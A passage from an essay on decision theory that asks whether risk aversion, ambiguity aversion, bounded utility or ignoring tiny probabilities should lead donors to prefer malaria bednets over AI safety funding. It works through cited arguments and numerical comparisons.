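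Waiting lowers the chance of a utopia on the other planet from 70% to 35%, and its weight from 0.49 to about 0.12. It also halves the chance of a dystopia, from 30% to 15%, but lowers its weight only from 0.51 to about 0.28. More of the new middle outcome's weight comes from the best outcome than from the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a strong reason to abandon the rule.

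## Choosing between caution about the world and caution about one's own effect

Two donors can have the same risk function and still disagree about AI safety, because one is cautious about the world and the other about their own effect. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these two attitudes. The first donor worries about a catastrophe, regardless of who might have prevented it. The second worries about spending money that achieves nothing, which is the probable result of almost any gift to AI safety.

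### Rerunning the benchmark comparison

With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, a donor with k = 2 who is cautious about the world values the AI option at nearly 8,000 times the bednets. If the donor instead applies the same risk function, p², to the difference the money makes, the AI option gets much less weight. The $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which squares to a weight of 1 in 10 billion. The 250,000 lives that bednets save still count in full.

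| Lives at stake | AI safety, $1 billion | Bednets, $1 billion | AI safety, $10,000 | Bednets, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10,000 | 250,000 | 0.000001 | 2.5 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁸ | 250,000 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 250,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 |

For $1 billion, AI safety loses only on the smallest future, where it scores a twenty-fifth as much as bednets. For $10,000 it loses on two of the three. (The table treats the 2.5 lives as certain, which slightly flatters bednets, since so small a gift might save nobody.)

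The size of a gift does not affect the choice of a donor who maximises expected value, but it can change the choice of a donor who is cautious about their own effect. Suppose 10¹⁸ lives are at stake and 100,000 of these cautious donors have $10,000 each. If they each consider only their own gift, they all choose bednets. If they hand the money to a manager who has the same risk function but considers the whole $1 billion, the manager chooses AI safety. Pooling the money changes the choice even though it does not change what the money would achieve for either cause.

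The two larger futures also look better in the table than they should. The estimate of 10¹⁸ lives comes from a one-in-a-billion chance of 10²⁷, and a donor who is cautious about their own effect has to square that chance too. The $1 billion then has a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives, and squaring that chance gives a score of a tenth of a life. So AI safety wins on the larger estimates only if the donor is fairly confident that preventing the catastrophe would lead to such a large future.

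### Large futures and the chance of doing harm

Under the risk function pᵏ, the two options in the benchmark comparison are equally good when 250,000 × 100,000ᵏ lives are at stake. That is 25 billion lives at k = 1, about 8 trillion at k = 1.5 and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ at k = 2. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, bednets become the better option when k rises above about 1.7 for the full $1 billion, or about 1.4 for a $10,000 gift. Both values are well below Buchak's rough limit of 2.6.

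Under any risk function of this kind that gives a chance p a weight r(p) above zero, AI safety still scores higher whenever the number of lives at stake exceeds 250,000 ÷ r(p). Caution about one's own effect therefore does not avoid fanaticism unless the donor also puts an upper limit on value or gives some chances no weight at all.

This changes if the gift could cause the catastrophe as well as prevent it. Let q be the chance that it does harm, p the chance that it helps and L the number of lives at stake. Buchak's formula, applied to the difference made, gives

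L × (pᵏ − 1 + (1 − q)ᵏ), or about L × (pᵏ − k × q)

At k = 2 and p = 1 in 100,000, this is negative if q is above 1 in 20 billion. The gift would have to be 200,000 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, whereas a donor who maximises expected value needs it only to be more likely to help than to harm. If the result is negative, a larger future can't make it positive, because L multiplies a negative number.

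Greaves and MacAskill claim only that AI safety work is more likely to succeed than to backfire. They would need a much stronger claim to justify that work to someone who is cautious about their own effect.

### Whether a benevolent person would be cautious in this way

Greaves and colleagues define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one option to another exactly when it is better. They argue that wanting to make a difference can lead to different preferences. In one of their examples, Jacinta and Abdullah both see a child drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would carry out the rescue more efficiently, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who helps.

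A more promising measure of the difference a person makes compares the outcome with what would have happened if they had done nothing. By this measure, Jacinta does more good by standing aside. Now suppose Jon can help after a landslide. He will save six people if the disaster is severe, with 14 still dying, or two if it is mild, with one still dying. Oddly, if he wants to make the largest possible difference, he will hope for the severe disaster. But the severity isn't up to him, and he ought to help in either case.

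Someone who maximises expected value will rank their options the same way whether they look at the world or at their own effect, because subtracting what would have happened anyway takes the same amount from every option's expected value. With caution, the two rankings can differ, as Greaves and colleagues show with a coin toss in which the numbers measure how good the world is. The version below gives a value to one of their quantities so that p² can be applied.

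| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 30 |
| Difference made by A | 10 | 10 |
| Difference made by B | 0 | 30 |

Suppose that doing nothing leads to an outcome worth 0 or 10, with equal chances. Option A adds 10 in either case, so it leads to 10 or 20. Option B adds 30 in the first case and nothing in the second, so it leads to 30 or 10. B stochastically dominates A, so it is better for the world by any standard that considers only how good the outcomes are and how likely. But a donor who weights a probability p of making a difference by p² gives A a score of 10 and B only a quarter of 30, or 7.5. They choose A because it is certain to achieve something.

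This is a serious objection to the attitude as a general policy, but it doesn't show that choosing bednets is a mistake. In the benchmark comparison, taken on its own, neither option dominates the other. Bednets are certain to save 250,000 lives even if the catastrophe happens, while AI safety makes the best futures slightly more likely.

The attitude may also be repairable. One proposal in *Better difference-making views* is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcomes happen in the same state. In the coin example, the donor would compare B's worse outcome with the worse outcome of doing nothing, and B's better outcome with the better one. B's differences become 10 and 20, while A's are still 10 and 10, so the donor chooses B. Sorting changes nothing in the benchmark comparison. The AI option still has a 1 in 100,000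 chance of making an enormous difference, so bednets still win at k = 2 if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake.

### Splitting donations and collective failure

Caution about one's own effect would explain why so many people divide their giving between charities. Mustafa, another of Greaves and colleagues' characters, has $1,000 to divide between a malaria charity and a deworming charity, and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If the two chances are independent, splitting the money cuts the risk of achieving nothing to 25%. Suppose that either charity, if it works, would do two units of good with the whole sum and one with half. At k = 2, giving everything to one charity scores 0.5 and splitting scores 0.625. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, accepts that avoiding risk can be a good reason to split. A donor who maximises expected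 value would give everything to whichever charity looked better, even if only slightly.

When several donors each play safe in this way, together they can be certain to do less good than if they had all taken the risk. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing half a life. The risky one has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and the two risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. At k = 2, the risky project scores 1 and the safe one 1.5, so both men play safe and together achieve the equivalent of saving three lives. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives for certain.

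The example depends on risks that offset each other. The risks of two gifts to the same AI safety project don't offset each other, because the gifts succeed or fail together. But if one or the other of two rival approaches to AI safety is bound to work, donors who back different approaches are in much the same position as Rio and Renzo.

Benevolent people can also fail together for other reasons, for instance because they can't communicate and guess wrongly about each other's plans. Greaves and colleagues reply that Rio and Renzo know all the facts and have identical attitudes, so the fault must lie in the attitudes. It is harder to explain why two people who are cautious only about the world, but to different degrees, can also end up with a result that is certain to be worse. Greaves and colleagues don't regard their argument as conclusive, but they suggest that this failure comes from the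 mismatch in caution, whereas Rio and Renzo fail even though their degrees of caution match.

Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by caring about the difference they make as a pair. But they have no obvious reason to stop at two people, and the more donors they include, the closer they come to simply caring about the world.

People who want to be confident of making a difference may be looking for meaning in their own lives. Someone whose donations saved hundreds of children has clearly done something significant, while someone who gave the same amount to reduce a risk that never materialised may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues find this motive understandable but doubt that it is coherent for people who hope to find meaning through benevolence.

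A donor might instead defend caution about their own effect as a rule of thumb, because people can estimate what a gift adds but not how good the world is overall. That justifies focusing on the difference a gift makes, but not being cautious about it, since maximising the expected difference requires no more knowledge of the rest of the world.

### Known and unknown odds

So far the donor has known the chance of success. Many people dislike unknown probabilities as such, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. People offered $100 for drawing a given colour often prefer the first urn, whichever colour it is.

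This preference seems inconsistent with expected utility. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red acts as if the chance of red in the second urn were below 50%. If they also prefer the first urn when betting on black, they act as if the chance of black in the second were below 50% too, although every ball is red or black.

Ambiguity aversion seems to favour bednets over AI safety, because trials have measured the effects of bednets, while the case for AI safety relies on judgement. Greaves and MacAskill give two replies. One is that an altruist should dislike ambiguity about how the world will go, not about their own contribution. Suppose one urn holds a known mix of red and black balls, and another holds an unknown mix. Someone will receive $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, and may add a bet that pays $100 on black from either urn. If they choose the known urn,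 they could end up with $200, $100 or nothing, at odds they don't know. If they choose the unknown urn, the same ball decides both bets, so they receive exactly $100. That added bet has unknown odds, but it removes all the ambiguity from their overall position.

The risk of extinction is already very ambiguous, with estimates from about 1% to 50%. Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that work on reducing that risk makes the future more ambiguous. That is fair, but they don't show that the work makes the future less ambiguous either, so their point removes an objection to AI safety work without adding much to the case for it.

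Their other reply is that ambiguity aversion is irrational, which they call a fairly widespread consensus. They add no argument of their own, but they cite defences of its rationality by Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018) and by Stefánsson and Bradley (2019). Buchak also thinks that ambiguity aversion can give a donor good reason to divide their money. A defender can say that assigning a probability of 50% for both urns ignores a real difference between knowing what an urn contains and having no idea. Someone can respond to that difference without believing that red and black are both unlikely.

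Even if ambiguity aversion is rational, applying it to one's own effect can lead to the same collective failure. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the first urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the second does the equivalent of saving 10.5. If both choose the second urn, exactly one of them wins, so together they are certain to achieve 10.5. If each is averse enough to ambiguity in her own result, both choose the first urn and achieve 10. Unlike caution about one's own effect, though, this kind of ambiguity aversion need not lead a person acting alone to choose a dominated option.

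### Rethink Priorities' estimates

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy's October 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares charitable projects under several kinds of caution. It covers catastrophic risks in general, not only those from AI. The "risky" projects in the table have more expected value than the "conservative" ones, but they are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy assumed that the effects of short-lived projects last 100 to 1,000 years and that those of long-lived projects last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

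The scores are powers of ten per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, −3 means a similar amount of harm, and 0 means less than 10 units either way. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column can be compared.

| Project | Expected value | Caution about the world | Caution about own effect | Strong ambiguity aversion about the cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
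| Catastrophic risk: risky, long-lived | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Catastrophic risk: conservative, long-lived | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Catastrophic risk: risky, short-lived | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Catastrophic risk: conservative, short-lived | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation (bednets) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle columns apply Buchak's rule, first to the state of the world and then to the difference the donor makes. For the state of the world, Duffy combined the possibilities that hens are suffering immensely, that shrimp are, and that a catastrophe destroys the value of the future. Here the long-lived projects remain well ahead of bednets. When the caution concerns the donor's own effect, all four catastrophic-risk projects become worse than doing nothing.

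Mild caution is enough to produce this reversal. The donor in the table would give up saving 10 people for certain only if the chance of saving 1,000 instead were at least 5%, which corresponds to a k of about 1.5 in a risk function of the form pᵏ. Duffy found that even a donor who required only 3%, or a k of about 1.3, would reject every catastrophic-risk project in the study. Long-lived effects don't help the case for these projects, because they make any harm larger as well as any benefit.

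Duffy also tried weighted linear utility, which gives bad results extra weight based on how bad they are rather than where they rank. At a moderate setting, the two risky projects and the long-lived conservative one again came out as harmful, and the short-lived conservative one scored about zero.

In the last column, a lower chance of catastrophe counts as a benefit in itself, even if the catastrophe would never have happened. The most pessimistic estimates of how much a project changes that chance also get extra weight. Only the risky projects do badly under this rule. A donor who reasons this way could still support AI safety work, but would look for projects with little chance of backfiring.

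Many of Duffy's inputs are guesses, and the results apply only to small donations. A correction in November 2023 concerned shrimp slaughter, which is not in the table.

Rethink Priorities (2026) has built a newer model. In May, it launched a fund that uses the model to divide donations between causes. Its *How the Donor Compass model works* gives scores for a donor who values only human welfare and counts effects more than 500 years away at a tenth of their value. The "upside sceptical" column gives less and less weight to results above the 97.5th percentile of a fund's simulated outcomes, and none above the 99.9th.

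| Fund | Expected value | Upside sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

GiveWell's score hardly changes, because its best simulated results are close to its typical ones. The AI fund's expected value is positive, but its sceptical score is negative and about 25 times as large. The gains in the best few per cent of simulations therefore exceed the net losses in the rest by only about 4%, so a slightly lower chance of success would make even the expected value negative. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that the 97.5% threshold is a judgement call and that a different threshold would have given different results.

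A donor unsure which attitude to take can average the two columns, weighting each by their confidence in that attitude. The astronomical numbers often dominate such an average, but they don't for the AI fund. Sentinel Bio comes out better than doing nothing once the donor has about 5% confidence in plain expected value, while the AI fund does so only at about 96%.

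## Putting an upper limit on value

Another way to avoid being ruled by tiny chances is to use bounded utility, which leaves the probabilities alone but makes extra lives count for less and less as the total approaches a fixed ceiling. A simple curve of this kind is

u = 1 − e^(−V/B)

where e is about 2.718, V is the number of lives an outcome contains beyond those in the catastrophe outcome, and B sets how fast value levels off. The catastrophe scores 0 and nothing quite reaches 1. An outcome with B extra lives scores 0.63 and one with five times B scores 0.993. So if B is 100 billion, a future of 10¹⁴ lives on Earth and a future of 10³⁶ lives across the Milky Way are worth practically the same.

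When V is small compared with B, the curve is nearly straight and each life adds about 1/B. A small probability p of any outcome, however good, is therefore worth at most about p × B lives saved for certain. If B is 25 billion and Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger is honest, he should give up at most 0.025 lives for that chance, or $100 at the cost of saving a life with bednets. With the same B, the St. Petersburg game, whose expected number of lives is infinite, is worth about 35 lives.

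The usual technical reason for a limit is to block such games. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, explains how the limit follows from continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B. A game with infinite expected utility breaks this rule, because a trillionth of infinity is still infinite. If utility had no limit, someone could always construct such a game. The economist Robert Aumann, whom Tarsney quotes, found unlimited utility hard to accept even without the paradox, because it leads to fanaticism.

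### Two ways to apply the limit

Suppose first that the limit applies to the difference a donor makes, so that V counts the lives the money saves. The AI option in the benchmark comparison has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a result close to the ceiling, which is worth 0.00001. Bednets save 250,000 lives for certain, which is worth about 250,000/B. AI safety wins when

B > 250,000 × 100,000 = 25 billion lives

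This is the same number as the break-even stake in the original comparison, but it is now a threshold for B, the donor's upper limit on value, instead of for the number of lives at stake. If B is lower, bednets stay ahead even with 10⁴⁵ lives at stake.

Most discussions of bounded utility apply the limit to the whole world instead. In the 0.1% of cases where catastrophe happens, V is close to zero and the lives that bednets save count in full. In the other 99.9%, the world will contain 10¹⁴ more lives anyway, so the curve is almost flat and another 250,000 lives add almost nothing. The expected gain from bednets is therefore only 0.001 × 250,000/B, or 250/B. The AI option is still worth 0.00001, so it is better when B exceeds about 25 million.

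The table shows how many times as much the AI option is worth as the bednets, with 10¹⁴ lives at stake.

| B (lives) | Limit on the difference made | Limit on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0004 | 0.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.04 | 40 |
| 100 billion | 4 | 4,000 |
| 10 trillion | 400 | 380,000 |
| 1,000 trillion | 3,800 | 4,200 |
| No limit | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Limiting the value of the difference an action makes always weakens the case for AI safety, but limiting the value of the whole world can make the case much stronger than it is under expected value, by a factor of nearly 100 when B is 10 trillion. At that level, the curve has flattened enough that lives added to a flourishing world count for less, but having such a world at all still counts in full.

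The lower threshold is also very easy to meet. If B were only 25 million, a world with 125 million more lives than the catastrophe outcome would already have 99% of all the value a world could have, which hardly anyone believes.

The result depends on the future being vast if there is no AI catastrophe. If there is a one in ten chance that something else ends humanity soon afterwards, bednets count in full in about 10% of cases instead of 0.1%, and the threshold for B rises from 25 million to about 2.8 billion. Thorstad's point about later dangers therefore matters here too, but more because those dangers raise the value of bednets than because they lower the value of survival.

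Both thresholds stay the same for a gift of $10,000, which isn't true for donors who apply Buchak's rule to their own effect. But a limit on the difference made shares the other fault of that approach, which is that it can lead donors to choose what is worse for the world. In the coin example from Greaves and colleagues, a donor whose value levels off at around 10 units still picks option A, although option B is better.

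### Small cuts in risk can still win

An upper limit on value rules out long shots that give up a certain good outcome for a tiny chance of a wonderful one. But Tarsney's proof about circular preferences implies that a bounded maximiser must still sometimes prefer a tiny shift in probability to a sure benefit.

He gives a condition for when this happens. If the shift makes a good future slightly likelier, and that future is close to the ceiling, the condition is

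(ceiling − utility of catastrophe) ÷ (gain from the sure benefit if catastrophe happens) > (chance of catastrophe) ÷ (cut in that chance)

In the benchmark comparison, the right-hand side is 0.1% divided by 0.001%, or 100. The left-hand side is B/250,000, so the two sides are equal when B is 25 million, the same threshold as before.

Only the ratio of the reduction in risk to the existing risk matters, so even a tiny reduction can be valuable. Suppose B is a trillion and the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. Lowering that chance by 1 in 4 trillion is then worth as much as saving 250,000 lives for certain. If catastrophe were otherwise certain, the reduction would have to be a million times larger, 1 in 4 million, to be worth as much. A bounded maximiser therefore has less reason to take a long shot at preventing catastrophe as catastrophe becomes more likely.

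Tarsney considers a version in which the curve becomes flat, so that every outcome at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives gets the same utility. This satisfies something close to a general ban on fanatical choices, because some sure improvement is always large enough to beat any small shift in probability. But that improvement would have to raise even the catastrophe to the flat part of the curve, and bednets do far less good than that. If the flat part starts a trillion lives above the catastrophe, the AI option is still worth 40,000 times as much as the bednets. Tarsney also finds the view implausible, because it implies that a choice between risky options should ignore whether one more person lives or dies in an excellent world.

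### The zero point and the baseline risk

The formula above has an upper limit but no lower one, so a donor who applied it to their own effect would be fanatical about avoiding harm. With B at 100 billion, a loss of 10¹⁴ lives scores about −10⁴³⁴. The simplest way to add a lower limit is to replace the curve for negative values with a mirror image of the positive side, e^(V/B) − 1, which levels off at −1.

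The choice of which outcome counts as zero then matters a great deal, because the curve is steepest near zero. In the next table, the limit still applies to the value of the whole world, but the zero point changes.

| Outcome with a utility of zero | AI safety wins when B exceeds |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe | 25 million lives |
| Midway between the catastrophe and the good future | Any B |
| The good future | 25 billion lives |

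If zero is set at the good future, the lives that bednets save almost certainly fall on the steepest part of the curve, so they keep nearly all their value. If zero is midway between the catastrophe and the good future, both likely outcomes lie on flat parts of the curve, and bednets add almost no value in either. The same applies if zero is an empty world and the catastrophe is a misaligned AGI filling the galaxy with suffering machines. The catastrophe is then near the lower limit of value and the good future near the upper limit, so moving even a little probability from the catastrophe to the good future is worth more than anything bednets can add.

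The shape of the curve also matters. Someone might count in V the roughly one hundred billion people who have already lived. On the exponential curve, this doesn't affect the comparison while V stays above zero, because adding a fixed number of lives to every outcome shrinks all differences in utility by the same factor. On another bounded curve, u = V/(V + B), it removes the threshold, and AI safety wins at every B. Two donors could therefore agree on the ceiling and on every probability but still disagree because they chose curves of different shapes.

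The effect of the baseline risk depends on what happens to the cut as the risk grows.

| Chance of catastrophe | Threshold for B if the cut stays at 1 in 100,000 | Threshold for B if the cut is 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25 million | 25 million |
| 5% | 1.25 billion | 25 million |
| 50% | 12.5 billion | 25 million |
| 99% | 24.75 billion | 25 million |

The zero point is again the catastrophe. The middle column approaches the 25 billion figure for a donor who limits only the value of their own effect, because when catastrophe is nearly certain, there is almost no chance of a good future that would make bednets look trivial. The last column may be the better guide, since Greaves and MacAskill derived the cut in risk as a share of the existing risk.

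### What a limit costs

A bounded maximiser is extremely cautious on the upper part of the scale. On the exponential curve, someone with a B of 25 billion would refuse a fair coin toss that might lose 18 billion lives, however many lives they could win. On the mirrored lower part, they are just as extreme in seeking risk. In a bad enough world, they would accept a fair coin toss that might spare 18 billion people a miserable life, however many more miserable lives losing would create.

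Kosonen gives examples, drawn from Beckstead and Thomas, in which this looks callous. Suppose a coin toss will lead to a great many unhappy lives on heads, or to one person getting a lollipop on tails. Near the floor, the gamble can rank higher on the scale if heads instead leads to vastly more unhappy lives and tails to two lollipops. Near the ceiling, a chance of one extra headache can outweigh an equal chance of vastly more happy lives.

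What happened in the past can also matter more than it should. In another of her cases, one option creates very many happy lives if humanity's past was great, which is likely, and the other creates a few if it was mediocre. Suppose B is 10 billion and there is a 90% chance that history has gone better than feared, by the equivalent of 100 billion good lives. The donor would then prefer creating 5 million happy lives if history was mediocre (a 10% chance) to creating any number if it was great (a 90% chance). This is a version of the objection from unaffected lives, and it applies even though the rejected option is likelier to succeed and would create far more happy lives.

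Ex ante Pareto is the principle that an option is better if it gives at least one person better prospects and nobody worse ones. Kosonen's main result is a proof that bounded utility violates this principle when the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being. The table below gives numbers for one of her cases. If Alice gambles, a coin toss decides how well off she is. The same toss decides how well everybody else's lives go, whether or not she gambles.

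| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's well-being if she gambles | 80 | 40 |
| Alice's well-being if she plays safe | 50 | 50 |
| Total for everyone else | 1,000 | 0 |

Suppose the gamble is better for Alice because it gives her 60 units on average instead of 50. With B at 100 units, the scale gives the gamble 0.44 and the safe option 0.39 if she is the only person who exists. Once the others are included, the gamble gets 0.66 and the safe option 0.70, because her possible gain now falls in a world that is already close to the ceiling, while her possible loss falls in a world where it counts in full. The rule therefore picks the safe option, even though it is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else.

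Making Alice more cautious doesn't help. Kosonen considers a bet with an even chance of raising or lowering Alice's well-being by a fixed amount. If a rule allowed this bet whatever the total well-being of everyone else, each equal step up in the total would have to add at least as much utility as the last, so utility would have no upper limit. If the rule always forbade the bet, each equal step down would have to subtract at least as much as the last, so utility would have no lower limit. A rule with both limits must therefore allow the bet at some levels of other people's total well-being and forbid it at others, although the bet is equally good for Alice every time.

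A defender could say that a loss matters more in a world with little else good in it. That view is coherent, but it requires Alice to give up a good bet because of strangers the bet can't affect. It is also awkward for utilitarians, who often appeal to ex ante Pareto when they argue against egalitarians. However, Kosonen doesn't think the result favours small-probability discounting, because she finds that discounting violates ex ante Pareto too.

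### Where the limit should be

Continuity implies that utility has a limit but doesn't determine what it is. A donor with a B of 10 billion and one with a B of 100 billion can disagree about the benchmark comparison, at least when they consider the difference they make. The argument for a limit is therefore incomplete without a reason to choose a particular number.

One could set B by working backwards from intuitions about cases. Someone who would give up at most a thousand lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of any good, however large, has a B of 10¹⁵ and should fund AI safety on either reading. Someone who would give up at most one life for a one-in-a-million chance has a B of a million and should buy bednets on either reading. Both answers seem sensible, yet the limits they imply differ by a factor of a billion. A limit chosen to produce a particular result in the benchmark comparison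 could not be used to test that comparison.

A better justification would explain why value levels off. Beckstead and Thomas grant that extra years in one person's life might add less and less value, since the life could become repetitive, though they are sceptical even there. The idea is harder to apply to separate people, because the ten-billionth person saved has as much to lose as the first and doesn't experience the other rescues as repetition. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful about a lower limit, because additional years of misery don't seem to become less bad.

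Tarsney thinks the value of outcomes is settled before any question about risk arises, so it would be odd to deny that saving a life improves the world just to make decision theory easier. A bounded maximiser can agree and say that the curve only describes how much weight value should get in risky choices. But then facts about value can't determine B, and it is hard to see what could, except the donor's attitude to risk.

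### Trading extinction risk for growth

Economists can fit a utility curve for money by looking at what people pay to avoid dying. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses such a curve to ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, a society can run an advanced AI system for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person by about 10% and carries a fixed risk of human extinction. If people survive until the society switches the system off, their consumption stays permanently at the level it has reached.

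The utility of a year of life is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's, death has a utility of zero, and γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū. Americans' spending on safety implies that they value a year of life at about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so Jones chooses ū to make a year of life today worth six years of consumption. A year of life today then has a utility of 6, and ū is 7 if γ = 2 and 6.5 if γ = 3.

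The society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With a risk of 1% a year, that ratio is 10. The last column of the table, calculated from the same curves, shows the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for unlimited consumption.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted | Largest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
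|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 8% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should never switch the system on, whichever of the three curves it uses. Jones says the two risk figures are "completely made up", and the exercise is meant to show how much the answer changes when they or γ change. The model also implies that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption would improve their lives more.

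Unlike a limit on lives, the limit in this model restricts how much each person can gain from being richer. It leaves the value of being alive untouched, so a tighter limit makes the society more careful about extinction. The size of the future population does not affect the decision, because every future person shares in both the growth and the risk. This assumes that growth stops when the AI does. If people could wait and get the same benefits more safely later, future generations would lose little from the delay but a great deal from extinction.

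The LessWrong post *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth* objects that the main result is close to an assumption, since people with sharply curved utility obviously won't risk much for a wonderful future. It reports that the lowest cutoff for acceptable extinction risk in Jones's fuller model is about 2%. That figure assumes that growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, that extra wealth loses its value very quickly and that AI doesn't help people live longer.

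The last assumption matters most to Jones's cautious results. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they can be compared directly with the years lost to extinction. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years at the same quality of life, a person who cared only about their own expected years would accept any chance of extinction below 50%. Jones finds that such gains can make large risks acceptable even at high values of γ, and even for a society that gives the future nearly as much weight as the present.

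## Ignoring very small probabilities

Small-probability discounting changes the probabilities but not the value of lives. A donor treats any probability below a threshold as zero, scales up the rest so that they add to 1, and maximises expected value. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 as an answer to the St. Petersburg game. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 tosses count, so the game is worth about 13 lives instead of infinitely many.

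Unlike an upper limit on value, a threshold doesn't limit how much a chance can be worth once it is likely enough to count. With the same threshold, someone offered the devil's trades would accept the first 9,205 and end up with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the night.

### Where to put the threshold

The naturalist Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000. According to Kosonen, this was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37, because nobody would worry about that difference. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, since he treats tossing tails at least 50 times in a row as something that won't happen.

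Monton thinks each person may set their own threshold within reason, though a threshold of one half would be irrational. Nicholas Smith, another defender of discounting, thinks that ignoring small probabilities is optional and that the threshold can differ between situations. Kosonen finds a personal threshold more acceptable for choices about one's own life than for judging which options are morally better, and a donor is making the second kind of choice.

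The benchmark comparison contains three probabilities that a donor might test.

| Probability | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe this century: 1 in 1,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| $1 billion prevents it: 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| $10,000 prevents it: 1 in 10 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |

If effects are proportional to spending, the smallest gift to AI safety whose effect counts is $10 billion under Buffon's threshold, about $690 million under Condorcet's and five cents under Monton's. Monton's threshold therefore makes almost no difference to AI safety donors. But it would rule out a $10,000 gift to asteroid detection, which on Kosonen's figures has a 1 in 33,000 trillion chance of preventing extinction.

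Buffon's example is a whole risk, like the chance of an AI catastrophe, while Condorcet's is a difference between two risks, like a donation's effect on that chance. Whether a donor compares the whole risk or the difference with the threshold can matter as much as where the threshold is set.

### Outcomes, states, tails and differences

The table shows what happens at Buffon's threshold when a donor has $1 billion and 10¹⁴ lives are at stake.

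| What the donor ignores | Probability tested | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable outcomes | 1 in 1,000 (catastrophe) | AI safety |
| Improbable states | 1 in 100,000 (the money prevents catastrophe) | Bednets |
| Extreme tails | 1 in 1,000 (catastrophe) | AI safety |
| Small differences between options | 1 in 100,000 (AI safety does better) | Bednets |

A donor who ignores very improbable outcomes still counts an AI catastrophe, as long as it is treated as a single outcome. In that case, AI safety remains 4,000 times as good as bednets.

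Each state specifies what would happen under each option. In one state, the catastrophe happens whatever the donor does. In another it never happens, and in a third it happens unless the donor funds AI safety. Only the third gives the donor a reason to choose AI safety, and its probability is 1 in 100,000. If the donor ignores that state, money spent on AI safety achieves nothing, while bednets still save 250,000 lives.

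To ignore the tails, a donor ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and drops the worst 1 in 10,000 and the best 1 in 10,000, measured by probability. This removes about a tenth of the catastrophe's probability, and the same amount under both options, leaving a risk of about 0.09% with bednets and 0.089% with AI safety. AI safety still reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, so the original calculation barely changes.

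Kosonen points out that, under this rule, extinction can count even if its probability is below the threshold. The future might be better than extinction, or it might be worse, for instance if it contains enough human and animal suffering. If both possibilities are likely enough, extinction falls in the middle of the range of outcomes, which the donor doesn't ignore.

The same feature makes the rule less useful against fanaticism. Someone who gives heaven a 1% chance already has a 1% chance of an outcome as good as anything the mugger offers. The mugger's prize is then not in the tail that the rule ignores, so this person may have to hand over the wallet. A donor can avoid this by applying the rule to the difference an option makes compared with doing nothing. But this version dismisses the AI option at Buffon's threshold, because the option's enormous benefit occurs in only 1 in 100,000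 cases.

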